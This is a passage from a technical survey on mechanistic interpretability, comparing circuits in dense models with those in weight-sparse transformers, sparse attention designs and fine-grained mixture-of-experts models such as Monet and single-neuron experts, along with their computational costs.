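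They also traced how the model answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

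These results weaken the case for assuming that dense models are unreadable when comparing them with sparse ones. Llama's activations are almost never exactly zero, yet few of its neurons have much effect on a particular answer. A sparse model with a circuit of 200 neurons would therefore not be an improvement on this task. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated networks and expert routing may both favour sparse circuits, but they tested only dense Llama and Gemma models. Running the same test on an MoE and a matched dense model would show whether routing makes circuits even smaller.

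A small circuit can still be hard to understand. The researchers left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their account of the Dallas question, and one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". For subject-verb agreement, preserving 80 percent of the effect took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

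A neuron can also have a clear role in one task and several unrelated roles elsewhere. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of SAE features separated concepts better than those of the models' own neurons. Dense neurons may therefore be good units for tracing one answer even if they are poor units for a general dictionary of what the model represents.

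### Sparse attention

Developers also make attention sparse to reduce computation on long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a design in which a small network, the lightning indexer, scores all earlier tokens, and attention then uses only the highest-scoring ones. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the model keeps 2,048 tokens, and the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism.

The selection gives researchers a record similar to the router's, because a token that the indexer skips cannot directly affect the current token in that layer. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, when one line of a long prompt contained the answer, a similar indexer selected 58 percent of that line's tokens, compared with 22 percent on average. The record is informative but includes a lot of irrelevant text. On a prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek's indexer excludes nothing, so it would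 not simplify circuit tracing, which researchers usually do on short prompts.

Much sparser attention makes circuits smaller. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and added an on-off gate to each attention link between two tokens. They then trained the models to use as few links as possible while keeping prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent. On a task that required copying a letter sequence, the number of attention heads needed to explain 90 percent of GPT-2's behaviour fell from 61 to 9. Across all tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

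Draye and colleagues designed this method for interpretability and doubt that selecting a fixed number of tokens would work as well. Their sparse GPT-2 averages far less than one link per token in each head, whereas a fixed selection must keep at least one link for every token, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve.

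## Models built to be readable, and what they cost

A few research groups have made models sparse in order to understand them, rather than to save money, and accepted the extra cost.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in an ordinary model with a residual stream of 2,048 entries reads from all of them, but a neuron in these models reads from only a handful. If the model spread a concept over many entries, few neurons could read it, so training favors keeping each concept in one or two places.

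To enforce the limit, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights and holds (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). If the next update gives (0.9, −0.3, 0.35, 0.1), the model keeps 0.9 and 0.35, replacing the second connection with the third. Training started with dense matrices, and the number of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. This gives the model time to adapt, unlike pruning after training. The researchers also limited activations, but only mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

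Gao and colleagues trained the models only on Python code, and most had eight layers. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. The researchers trained an on-off switch for every node, balancing circuit size against errors on the task, and fixed each node outside the circuit at its average activation. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

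Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The size of the difference depends partly on the measure. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes in a circuit. If five neurons read from five entries of the residual stream, a dense model has 25 edges between them, while a sparse model might have five. Part of the 16-fold difference could therefore arise even if both circuits had the same number of nodes.

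### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. It starts at the string's opening token, which contains a bracket and a double or single quotation mark. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to this token. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

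An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as each token's key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they copy from it. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies a number from it. A positive number makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

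The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes respond to a single thing across all the training text.

The researchers used a second circuit to test whether their explanation predicted behaviour. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as deep nesting. This method should fail on long lists because extra tokens dilute the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

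That is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. But the channels in this explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out have another 1,217. The researchers interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took one researcher about a day.

### Small circuits that are wrong

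Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three English tasks in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, measuring circuit size by the number of nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from measuring circuit size in edges.

However, Drori found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

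Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first name. A circuit could predict this word by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Both methods work when the two names differ in gender, as they always did in the examples used for the search. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81 percent of the time, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. The search often returned a circuit that was nearly always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

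One likely reason is that the search rewards right answers rather than agreement with the model's own computation, so it can keep or remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Drori also set excluded nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes.

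Drori regards this as a flaw in the search, not in sparse training. But the 16-fold figure remains uncertain, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a search that also requires circuits to behave like the model on new kinds of input.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is "import" or "from".

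To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

Here $CE_0$ is the original model's loss, $\Delta CE$ is the increase when the weight is missing everywhere, and $CE_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. The inverse score is the same calculation with the weight present only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse score, and its final score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score.

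Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the passing mark of 0.75. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
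|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, but the percentages changed by up to 30 percentage points.

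Part of the gap may arise because a single weight does little in a dense model. When a weight's effect is tiny, its score depends heavily on which text the researchers used. In Pythia-70M, only about half of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the sparse models. The low dense scores show that a single weight is a poor unit for explaining a dense model, but they don't rule out readable neurons or circuits.

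Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed. Some may have had a role that the rules could not express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens and most list only a few of them. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does. However, they can be more specific than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron responded to numbers in general, while its nine incoming weights had separate rules for numbers with one, two and three digits.

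### Why sparse weights cost so much

Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the more flexible cores that can skip scattered zeros. In theory, skipping zeros would therefore be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights were nonzero, but the researchers found that in practice the share had to be below 1 percent.

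Their sparsest models meet that condition when finished, but not during training. To choose which connections to add, the training procedure has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, and the first part of training is dense. If a processor multiplies the full matrices, a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one, the top of the reported range. Gao and colleagues doubt that special chips would close the gap, because a chip that can route each weight separately needs space for the wiring.

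The researchers also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion weights to process one token of input. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, but most of the added computation involved zeros. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same width improved predictions but made circuits larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge.

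In a short forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside of the method. Gao considers it worthwhile because researchers can then be certain that no stray connections interfere with the circuit.

### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Frontier models are dense or mixtures of dense experts, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention and feed-forward block. A bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into those of the sparse model, $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates them back. One part of the training loss penalizes translation errors:

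$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d), h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s), h_i^d\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations. Further loss terms penalize any difference between the dense model's predictions and those made when a text passes through the first layers of one model, then a bridge, then the remaining layers of the other model. Without these terms, the two models could have similar activations but compute different things from them.

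The researchers then found the entry that stores the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model. They changed it from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" as "while True" and write a colon after it, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a very small dense model, so bridges are still more a proposal than a working tool. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model does.

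Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a much cheaper way to get sparse connections from a dense model. They approximated each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices this way and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

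On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance, so those circuits were not necessary. This was not a strong test of sparse training, because only about 68 percent of the model's weights were zero, a far smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and its activations had no limit.

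Yan and colleagues also replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, and again needed fewer connections per circuit than with transcoders. Their method makes connections sparse by design, which partly explains the low count, but they also report fewer units. It is less certain whether people can understand the units. The researchers labelled six high-ranking units in a task about comparing numbers, and four of them related to numbers, quantities or measurements.

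### Monet and its quarter of a million experts

Other groups kept the mixture-of-experts design but made the experts small enough that each might serve a single function. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built layers with 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would take too much memory. They estimate that a million experts with one neuron each would add 4.3 billion weights to every layer of a model with a residual stream of 2,048 entries.

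Monet instead assembles experts from parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 bottom halves, which read from the residual stream, and 512 top halves, which write to it. Any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives $512^2 = 262{,}144$ experts:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i^1) + b_j^2$$

Here $U_i$ and $b_i^1$ belong to bottom half $i$, and $V_j$ and $b_j^2$ to top half $j$. The router scores the two lists separately and multiplies the scores. Another version splits experts into left and right halves and performs somewhat better. One extra loss term spreads the load evenly, and another trains the router to choose a single half with high confidence. In an example Park and colleagues published with the code, between 11 and 102 experts are active on each token.

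The researchers trained Monet models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with dense models of nearly the same size. The better version of Monet averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below the dense models across eight benchmarks, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below when prompts included five worked examples. When the researchers removed the experts most associated with one subject or programming language, the model lost ability in that area but kept most of its ability in others. This suggests that groups of experts are dedicated to a subject, in the sense used earlier.

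The evidence about single experts is weaker, because it consists of selected examples rather than a measured share. One expert, labelled "chemical compounds", responds to the formulas of sulphur oxides, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names of food products. It may detect text that looks like chemical notation rather than chemistry.

The experts are also not fully independent, because each shares its bottom half with 511 others and its top half with another 511. Raising the score of one half strengthens all the experts that contain it, so a researcher cannot easily steer a single expert.

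Monet loses the main efficiency benefit of a mixture of experts. It runs every bottom half on every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero, because sorting tokens among so many experts would be slow. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each half has 16 neurons, so the layer computes 8,192 neurons per token, as many as a typical dense layer of that width. After the same number of training tokens, this Monet model averaged 47.8 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 50.2 percent for OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The two models have roughly similar numbers of active parameters but were trained on different data.

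### Sparse experts and single-neuron experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* introduces MoE-X, which has far fewer experts but makes each one sparse internally. The experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons output exactly zero, and the router tends to send each token to the experts that would activate the fewest neurons. Researchers then have fewer active neurons to explain.

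Xingyi Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on chess and ordinary text, and report better interpretability than with SAEs and lower perplexity than GPT-2. In chess, the position of every piece is known, so researchers can check neurons against a complete description of the board. The comparison with GPT-2 reveals little about how much performance MoE-X loses by being readable, because a mixture of experts can store many more weights than a dense model for the same computation. Comparing MoE-X with a conventional mixture of experts of the same size would show how much performance its sparse routing loses.

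Ternovtsii and Bilak reduced each expert to a single neuron in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 experts each. An expert reads one direction and writes another:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} w_i\, W_{\text{up},i}\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down},i}\,h)$$

The router places every token and every expert in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Researchers can therefore look up which experts are neighbours without running the model.

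The researchers call these experts monosemantic by construction, but the formula does not guarantee that. Every neuron in an ordinary ungated feed-forward layer also reads one direction and writes another, and many such neurons are polysemantic. When the researchers inspected the experts, they found that most were moderately polysemantic too.

Their interventions are more persuasive. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent on relevant prompts. Rewriting the output of an expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 46 percent and had no effect on unrelated prompts. Moving the router towards the time expert raised the probability of time words in 43 of 44 prompts. But blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them. The control was also weak.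 Blocking random experts had no effect, probably because the model was not using them on those prompts. Blocking a different active expert would have been a better comparison.

The model with the geometric router had a perplexity of 33.93, about 3.6 percent higher than the 32.76 of a model with an ordinary linear router. Ternovtsii and Bilak could steer the linear-router model as well. The geometric router mainly made it easier to find the right expert.

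*Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a related design with single-neuron experts, is more cautious. It describes trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, in which groups of experts specialize in code or biomedical text, but presents monosemantic experts as a goal not yet demonstrated. One obstacle, raised in a reader's comment, is that a model with several experts active at once could use one expert for dogs, another for cats and both together for birds. Each expert would look simple, but a researcher who labelled them separately would miss that together they represent birds. The same could happen in any model that runs more than one expert per token.

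### The distance to commercial designs

Gao and colleagues call ordinary mixture-of-experts models "weight-dense" because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero. Routing limits which experts run, but every neuron in a selected expert can still depend on the expert's whole input. Commercial models also use fewer and much larger experts than the readable designs do.

| Model | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Active routed experts |
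|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | 262,144, assembled from 1,024 halves | 16 | 11 to 102 in one example |
| Geometric routing | 1,024 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 768 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 3,072 | 16 |

Scaling laws predict how far developers are likely to move towards smaller experts for reasons of cost. In 2024, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues fitted one in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They defined granularity $G$ as the number of small experts that replace one expert the size of a dense feed-forward layer. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the predicted loss is

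$$L(N, D, G) = c + \left(\frac{g}{G^{\gamma}} + a\right)\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. Finer experts reduce the loss, but each doubling of $G$ helps less than the one before, while the cost of routing keeps rising. Experts as large as a dense layer were almost never the best choice, and the best granularity rose with the training budget. Even for very large models, though, the predicted optimum was in the tens. Splitting a layer of 6,144 neurons into single neurons would mean a granularity of 6,144.

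*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Samira Abnar and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed training budget, larger models with a smaller share of active parameters reached lower loss, although denser models kept an advantage on some tasks, such as reading comprehension. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Changxin Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency kept improving as the active share fell, but that expert granularity worked best within a limited range. Economic pressure therefore favours more experts and sparser routing much more clearly than it favours tiny experts.

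The computation needed for routing helps explain why. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, scoring all 128 experts takes about 0.26 million multiplications per token in each layer, and running eight of them takes about 38 million. If every neuron were its own expert, the router would have to score 98,304 experts, which would take about 200 million multiplications, five times as many as running the same number of active neurons. Routing with two separate lists, as Monet does, would cut the scoring to under a million multiplications. But the processor would then have to fetch thousands of scattered neurons for each token, and this kind of work makes weight-sparse models slow.

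Experts have not become steadily smaller in recent releases. DeepSeek made its experts wider and more numerous between V3 and V4, and each expert in Kimi K3 has four times as many neurons as one in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The trend towards more experts will probably make routing records more informative, since each expert processes a smaller share of the text. It does little to make the dense computation inside an expert easier to interpret.

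Combining the approaches might do more. Gao and colleagues are interested in mixtures of experts with sparse weights, partly because a model that uses only some of its weights on each token might be able to have more nonzero weights before its features start to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about strict limits on active neurons. Across 35 small models, they found that loss followed

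$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the feed-forward layer relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 would therefore require a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They point out that commercial mixtures of experts already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a matching rise in computation. Their formula comes from very small models that choose each neuron individually, however, whereas a commercial router selects whole experts.
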